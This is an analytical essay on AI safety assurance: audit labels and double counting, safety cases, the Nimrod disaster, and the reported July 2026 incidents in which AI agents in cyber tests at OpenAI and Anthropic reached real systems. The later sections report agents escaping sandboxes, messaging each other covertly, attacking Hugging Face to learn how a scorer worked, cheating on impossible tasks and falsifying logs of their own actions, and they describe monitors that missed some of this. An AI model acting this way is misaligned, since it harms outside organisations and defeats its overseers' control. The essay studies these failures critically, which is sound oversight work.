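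Apollo's terms include some good protections. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. Similarly, financial auditors must qualify their opinion or decline to give one if a client withholds important evidence, so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for a clean result.

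### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who rely on interviews need employees who feel free to talk. In October 2026, three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI claimed the company had punished them for being outspoken or working with outsiders. OpenAI denied it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives both accounts.

Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had helped investigate that summer's security incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no details. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. The third, Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI fired her for accessing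 an executive's email. She said she had previously needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to outside assessors. They also said they agreed with the researchers that being able to monitor models is important. But CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* notes that when OpenAI first announced the departures, it did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled or how.

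Neither side has published conclusive evidence, and METR declined to comment. The accounts may be partly compatible, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator in good faith. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but the November agreement suggests that it did not.

The three researchers said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, interviews at OpenAI will give an auditor less reliable evidence than before, whichever account is right. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor, agreed before the work begins, would protect employees and make it easier for the company to act against real leaks.

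The company in the invented claim could avoid most of these ambiguities by reporting the auditor's opinion together with its limits. If it commissioned the three weeks of testing described above, it could replace "independently audited" with this:

> In June 2026 an outside firm, named on our website, spent three weeks testing version 5 of our model through an API. It found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The firm gave limited assurance and relied on our description of our safeguards. We chose and paid the firm. It did not examine our other models, whether we follow our safety framework, or whether the framework is adequate.

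## The argument that mixing the labels overstates safety

Even if every label in the invented claim is true in its narrow technical sense, a reader could become too confident, either by mistaking one label for another (such as taking a management system certificate as a test of a model) or by counting six labels as six separate reasons to trust the framework. The argument that both are mistakes has four premises. An "adequate" framework here means one that actually keeps risk acceptable.

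1. Each label answers a different question about a different object.
2. A label supports the claim that a framework is adequate only so far as adequate frameworks earn it more often than inadequate ones.
3. For many labels, that difference is small or nobody has measured it.
4. Several labels often rest on the same evidence.

If all four hold, anyone who treats one label as another, or counts several as independent, overstates the case for the framework.

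Few people would dispute that the labels describe checks with different purposes. In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation drew a similar distinction between compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing set of standards, and risk assurance, which is an open-ended examination of how the system works and what harm it could do. It noted that people in the AI debate use "audit" loosely for both.

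The premise about how often frameworks earn a label is ordinary logic. A driving licence from a strict examiner is good evidence that its holder can drive, because bad drivers seldom get one, but a licence from an examiner who passes everyone is no evidence of that.

It is much harder to find out how strict the examiners of AI frameworks are. Researchers would need a set of frameworks already known to be adequate or inadequate, and nobody has one. The nearest substitutes are studies of companies certified to older management standards and reviews of medical AI. The company studies measured ordinary pollution and business survival, and the medical reviews found that many approved products had no published study supporting them.

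### A worked example

Suppose half of 200 frameworks are adequate, and a label goes to 90% of the adequate ones and 60% of the inadequate ones. Then 90 adequate and 60 inadequate frameworks have the label. If a reader knows nothing else about a framework, learning that it has the label should raise their estimate of the chance that it is adequate from 50% to 60% (90 out of 150).

The same sum is easier to extend in odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. The label multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are a 60% chance. If a framework has three such labels, and they are independent, the odds go up by 1.5 three times:

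1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, and 3.375 ÷ 4.375 ≈ 77%

Labels are independent here if, among frameworks of the same quality, having one does not make another more likely. If three assessors read the same report and all accept it, their labels are not independent. The second and third add no evidence after the first, so the figure stays at 60%.

| What the reader learns | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the framework is adequate |
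|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% |
| One label | 1.5 | 60% |
| Three labels resting on one report | 1.5 | 60% |
| Three independent labels | 3.4 | 77% |
| Six independent labels | 11.4 | 92% |
| One test that 90% of adequate and 10% of inadequate frameworks pass | 9 | 90% |

The invented claim has six labels. Suppose each is as weak as the one in the example and all six rest on one report. The correct confidence would still be 60%, but a reader who counted the labels as independent would reach 92%, slightly more than the 90% that a highly discriminating test would justify. Mistaking one label for another can cause about as large an error, since a reader who takes the weak label for the discriminating test will reach 90% instead of 60%.

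In most real cases, the two assessments are partly independent. The second assessor might read the first one's report and make a few spot checks. Suppose that, among frameworks with the first label, the second assessor approves 95% of the adequate ones and 85% of the inadequate ones. The second label then raises the chance that a framework is adequate only from 60% to about 63%.

All these figures are invented, including the starting point of 50%. If only one framework in ten were adequate, the weak label would raise the chance that a framework is adequate from 10% to 14%, and passing the discriminating test would raise it to 50%. The example can show how much of someone's confidence comes from counting the same evidence twice, but readers can't use it to decide how far to trust a real framework, because nobody knows the right starting point for frontier AI.

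### One document for several rules

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its safety and security practices align with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers the models that both SB 53 and the EU AI Act regulate, and describes one process for assessing and reducing their risks. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of that approach.

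Writing one document for several rules is sensible, and OpenAI is open about having done it. But a hurried reader could mistake the references to California, the EU and ISO for three endorsements, when all three concern the same company process. A serious flaw in that process would undermine all three. Being "informed by" a standard is also much less than being certified to it.

A company can prevent this kind of double counting by telling readers where its evidence overlaps. The company in the invented claim might add a note like this to its list of labels:

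> Our certifier and the outside firm that tested version 5 both relied on our own description of our safeguards. If that description is wrong, both findings are weaker. Neither assessed whether our framework keeps risk acceptable, so their findings are not two confirmations that it does.

### Objections

Managers who keep good records and follow their own procedures probably make fewer mistakes. If so, labels about procedures are better evidence of safety than the argument implies. The finding that factories certified to ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than others gives this objection some support. But researchers would have to measure how strong the evidence from a procedural label is. A good release procedure may be a fair predictor of how often a chatbot leaks customer data but a poor predictor of whether the company would notice that a model can help to make a weapon. Even if procedures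 predict outcomes very well, three labels about the same procedures are still only one piece of evidence.

Another reply is that decisions can't wait for full validation. A hospital has to choose a supplier this year, and a regulator has to decide whether a model can stay on sale. That is true, but counting the evidence correctly doesn't require waiting. Suppose a buyer gains 1 unit from a deal if the supplier's framework is adequate and loses 3 if it is not. The deal is worth making only if the chance of adequacy is above 75%. If three labels rest on one report, a buyer who treats them as independent estimates that chance at 77% and signs. A buyer who counts them as one piece of evidence estimates it at 60%, and can ask for a better test, a smaller first contract or a right to withdraw. If the possible loss were 99 times the gain, the buyer would need to be 99% sure, and no figure in the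 table is close to that.

The categories also overlap. Auditors can rerun a company's tests, and a certification scheme can require applicants to pass a test. The CDEI thinks the two kinds of assurance reinforce each other. In its example, a developer runs its own red-teaming and impact assessments, and a third party then tests that work. This objection is correct within limits, so the first premise needs the word "usually". A certificate that required a company's model to survive a serious attack would be strong evidence, but its strength would come from the attack. A company that advertised the certificate and the test result separately would be counting one success twice.

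The last objection is that examining each label separately is unfair to companies that pay for audits, invite reviewers and earn certificates, because they have made more effort than companies that have done nothing. If they get no credit for this work, they may stop doing it. But under the argument they do get credit. In the example, one weak label is worth ten percentage points, and three independent ones are worth 27. Careful companies should welcome stricter counting, because loose counting gives a company with six copies of one weak finding more credit than a company that passed a discriminating test.

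A developer that publishes its limits in full may still look worse to customers than a competitor that simply writes "validated". No single company can fix that, which is a decent reason for regulators or large buyers to insist on common wording.

### How a safety case combines evidence

Safety engineers have an established method for combining different kinds of evidence, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies lessons from safety-critical industries to frontier AI, uses a standard definition that ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". Under this definition, whoever writes the case must specify what system and setting it covers, which makes it harder to mistake a part of the system for the whole.

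The writer begins with the claim to be proved, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Suppose that a company wants to show that its customer-service assistant gives attackers no serious help:

| Smaller claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The test requests resemble what attackers send | A peer-reviewed comparison with real attacks |
| The filter blocks at least 95% of those requests | An outside test |
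| The product uses the filter that the outsiders tested | An audit of the product |
| Staff retest the filter after every change | Records that a certifier sampled |
| The 5% that gets through is tolerable | Nothing yet |

This arrangement shows that each label serves a different purpose. It also makes visible the empty space in the last row, which would be easy to miss in a list of labels.

Confidence in a safety case can also be much lower than confidence in each of its claims. The company needs all five of the smaller claims to be true. If it closed the gap and became 90% sure of each, and the five were independent, it could be only 59% sure of the whole (0.9⁵). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studied part of a case about cyber misuse in which every claim was likewise necessary and independent of the rest. It concluded that high confidence in the individual claims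 would be very hard to reach, especially where they depend on judgements about the future, and that high confidence in a complete case would be harder still.

The paper suggests that results might improve if several different arguments, which engineers call legs, supported the same claim. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare this to using backup systems. Two different systems that can each do the job should be more reliable than one, and two different arguments for a claim should likewise inspire more confidence than either alone.

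How much confidence a second leg adds depends on what it shares with the first. If each leg has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If every error in either leg would come from the same faulty benchmark, the chance is still 20%. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby offer different methods for calculating confidence, depending on how independent and diverse the smaller claims are. A company that lists six labels in a row has not accounted for what they share.

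### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British maritime patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a two-year inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The design flaws went back decades.

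The Nimrod had a safety case, as regulations had required for military aircraft since September 2002. Three organisations had worked on it by March 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and completed the third phase, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

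Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team signed off the reports without reading them carefully and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without reading any of the reports.

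Someone at the ministry in 2005 could therefore have described the aircraft as assessed by its manufacturer, approved by the project team and checked by an independent adviser. All three relied on the same body of work, and the only organisation that knew that work well had not finished it. This is the same mistake as in the worked example. The approvals also matched what everyone already believed, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

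BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Investigators did have little wreckage to study, but the faults in the safety case were visible in its documents regardless of what started the fire.

In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common failings of military safety cases. Several apply directly to AI companies:

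- Consultants who had never examined the aircraft wrote the case.
- Writers set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, and did not look for reasons why it might not be.
- Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance.
- Nobody opened the document again once it was finished.

He wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable if people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short, involve the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. However, the evidence that safety cases work is weaker than their reputation suggests. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective regulatory tool. "We have a safety case" can become one more label, so a reader should ask what the argument is and who has tried to find flaws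 in it.

### Checking as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known general account of how checking can lose its purpose. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Power argued that being audited makes an organisation look legitimate whatever the auditors do. Auditors increasingly inspect an organisation's system for monitoring itself instead of its work, and organisations rearrange their work so that auditors can check it. In Power's account, new dangers are "ritually purified" in this way, which reassures the public.

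In the worked example's terms, a pure ritual is a label that adequate and inadequate frameworks receive equally often. It multiplies the odds by 1, so a reader who started at 50% should stay at 50%.

Similarly, Haddon-Cave recounts that a former inspector of railways told the public inquiry into Britain's Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

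Power's critics object that his argument is too sweeping. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, points out that he declined to define "audit", which let him treat financial, medical and environmental audits as one phenomenon. The four premises describe a similar fault, but one that leads to an optimistic conclusion instead of a pessimistic one. Maltby also thinks Power left out the people who want good audits and benefit from them. Her best example is a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that Nike commissioned and paid for. It revealed lethal dangers to workers making Nike's products in Vietnam. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*, likewise think audits could play a more positive role than Power generally allowed.

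In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three of the criticisms himself. One is that he tended to "sample on the dependent variable", meaning he tended to pick cases in which auditing had already become a ritual. Such cases can show that this happens but not how often. The other two are that he focused on Britain and offered no theory of the mechanism.

The critics are right that an audit need not be a ritual. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more truthfully after a reform stopped factories from choosing them. Power's thesis is best read as a warning that the process behind any label can become a ritual, so readers have to check each label separately. A useful test is whether the assessor has ever refused anyone. If every applicant passes, either the applicants are unusually good or the assessor would pass anyone.

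### Sound evidence without a label

People who learn to distrust labels can make the opposite mistake of dismissing evidence because no journal, certifier or auditor has approved it. Whether a missing label means anything depends on who tried to get it.

In the example of 200 frameworks, 50 have no label, and only 10 of those are adequate. If every company had applied, a missing label would lower the chance that a framework is adequate from 50% to 20%, making it stronger evidence than a label. Now suppose that only one company in ten applied, and that good and bad companies were equally likely to do so. Then 185 frameworks have no label and 91 of them are adequate, so the chance is 49%. Most current labels for AI frameworks are voluntary and new, so a missing label is usually closer to this second case.

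Some of the most useful evidence will never have a label. If a hobbyist posts a prompt that gets past a company's filter, and other people can do the same with it, the filter has a flaw. The company can't reasonably dismiss this because the hobbyist isn't accredited or because its own paper was peer-reviewed. Evidence without a label still needs checking, and an anonymous accusation that nobody can test deserves little weight.

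The Nimrod's managers had warnings of this kind. Fuel leaks had been common in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had grown used to them. A 1998 report warned that shrinking resources and growing demands could threaten the fleet's safety. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was under way, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, knew better than anyone how the aircraft behaved in use. They had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

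## Two developers' frameworks and the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Both companies had published safety frameworks, and outsiders had tested or reviewed parts of their work. The incidents make it possible to check how much of the frameworks, tests and reviews concerned what failed.

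### The record before July 2026

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Preparedness Framework, and a Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 from May 2026, and a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025 |
| Legal duties and codes | California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Signature of the EU's Code: not checked | California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Signature of the EU's Code: not checked |
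| Certificates and their scope | Not checked | Not checked |
| Peer-reviewed work on the framework | Not checked | Not checked |
| Outside tests and reviews | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 | US and UK government tests of safeguards, METR's review of part of the February 2026 risk report, and cyber tests built by an outside partner |
| Checks on whether the company follows its framework | Not checked | A review by Anthropic itself in 2024, and a promise of yearly outside reviews |
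| Audit with an assurance level | None found at AAL-2 or above | None found at AAL-2 or above |

"Not checked" leaves a question open, so it doesn't mean that a company lacks a certificate or has published no research. (AAL-2 is the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.)

In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic also credits government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute with materially improving the security of its systems.

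Anthropic follows several voluntary frameworks too, but Anthropic (2026) notes considerable overlap in their core requirements, so they are not separate reasons for confidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure its models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It therefore relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models away from the internet and the company's other systems.

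According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on its models began to get past those controls on 8 July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had by then detected the attack on its own and disclosed it publicly, without knowing who was responsible.

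METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way and looked for ways to cheat instead. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

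OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier:

- In late May, agents reached the internet, and an internal team observed some of this.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cyber test and advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

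The next day, agents got out through a different flaw.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

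Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that built the tests. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

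The first search also missed an incident. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning by explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

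### Who had examined the containment

Nothing in the table is known to have tested whether a model could escape its test environment. METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol used coding tasks. The model's cheating in that test now looks like a relevant warning, but only about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

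The government testers examined Anthropic's safeguards, and METR examined the company's argument about automated research. Anthropic's cyber tests with Irregular relied on containment, but neither company noticed that it was missing. An outside test can therefore be good evidence about a model even when nobody has checked the test environment.

Filling in the unchecked cells would probably not change this much. Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor nor a journal referee would have been required to try to break out. An AAL-2 audit would have had a better chance, since it includes logs and staff interviews.

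In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had been using its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. It admits that its wider security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Its published roadmap describes the goal of security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. That goal is mostly about protecting models from attackers, but in the July incidents outsiders needed protection from the models.

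### What failed and what remains open

The incidents are strong evidence against the specific claim that these companies' test environments kept models off the internet. They also cast doubt on the companies' ability to notice a failure. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July escape. Anthropic took about three months to find the April incidents and about seven months to find the January one. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, observed in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

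The incidents provide much less evidence about the safeguards on released products, because both companies had deliberately turned those off. Anthropic later tested its monitors against the three main cases. It concluded that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and a separate system for blocking dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. However, a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack. METR thought these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not assess this.

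Other parts of the frameworks need their own evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap in safeguards against biological weapons, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Nobody could have inferred that gap from the hacking incidents. The incidents also do not show whether either company would hold back a dangerous model.

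It is also unclear whether either company broke a rule, since a sandbox can fail even if a company followed every procedure in its framework. To establish a breach, somebody would have to compare a particular commitment about internal testing with what staff did. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but intent is more relevant to blame than to compliance.

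### Hindsight and failure rates

Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were harmful, or about one in 23,500, but this figure means very little as a failure rate. Four of the six attacked the same target, and all six took place in environments that one partner had built. The total also covers every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, so the rate among runs with an open connection could be far higher. Anthropic has not reported how many separate environments the runs used, which matters more for containment than the number of runs.

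A clean record would have been no better as evidence. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it knew of no case in which a model under test had attacked a real organisation, although at least two such cases had already happened. If 141,006 independent runs had produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.002%, but that bound holds only if somebody would have noticed a failure.

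Even a detailed account of one run can mislead. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped attacking once it recognised that the target was real. When the company later reran that model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

Comparing the two companies by number of incidents would be unfair for a similar reason. Anthropic searched its old records and published what it found, and a developer that never searched would appear to have a better record. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly points out that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, though they show the risk is real.

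Hindsight also makes warnings look more obvious than they were. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is fairly easy to understand, since staff had one alert from a test that was supposed to involve hacking. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents' persistence was a reason to expect them to find others.

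### How an investigation differs from an audit

An auditor checks a sample chosen to represent the whole against set criteria, while an investigator tries to explain something that has gone wrong. Because the investigator's evidence comes from that failure, even an excellent investigation can't show how often such failures happen. It also need not end with an opinion on whether the company met a standard.

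METR's work at OpenAI was an investigation in this sense. Two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee set out to answer seven questions, such as which models took part, what reasoning the models gave and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI set the period to investigate and asked METR to add a question about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's planned fixes, so OpenAI could not cite the investigation as outside approval of its claims about any of these.

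METR reports the terms in unusual detail:

| Matter | METR's account |
|---|---|
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine researchers |
| Missing access | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data, and no chance to test the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions |

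METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected some judgements during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

Some of the work resembled good auditing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI provided a much broader set. To check that this set was reasonably complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. It estimated that the agents in its set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

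The reliability of the evidence was a bigger problem. METR analysed most of the material with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. The agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful attempts. An auditor who relies on a company's logs would need to know whether the models being examined could have changed them.

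According to The Decoder, METR had separately proposed that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed them. The six days at OpenAI included neither step.

### What the companies changed

Most of the changes at OpenAI were to its procedures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, gave the incident as one of two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The other was early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level and that it needed stronger safeguards. This is some evidence that a threshold in the framework can trigger action, which the July incidents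 did not test.

OpenAI does not seem to have released a new version of its framework by late November, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that one was on the way. Who applies the framework is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a separate document on how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully follow it.

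OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, has introduced safety cases, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, the test missing from the earlier record.

OpenAI has published some results for its new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity and got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI knew exactly what the monitors had to find. A real incident in September was a better test. Containment failed again when a model in training reached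 the internet, but detection was much faster than in July. The monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person, and it asked outside testers to commit to new practices before it resumed their work. Testers should verify before every test that the environment has no internet connection, confirm that each task is possible, and tell the model which systems it may attack. These practices are clear enough to serve as audit criteria, but Anthropic does not describe any outside check that testers follow them.

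Anthropic also added tests for the behaviour behind the incidents. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, before the company knew about its incidents, so it was not a response to them.

Both companies have arranged more outside assessment, including the embedded evaluators they promised in September. The assignments OpenAI announced in November cover alignment and monitoring, and none is described as a test of containment. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published the results by late November. Its report that month on the speed of Anthropic's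 research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised a further report on where the company stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The company in the invented claim should also describe the conditions in which its outside testing took place. It could add this:

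> The outside firm tested version 5 in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. We checked the connection before the first test, reviewed the network logs afterwards, and found no outside contact. No independent team has tried to break out of the environment.
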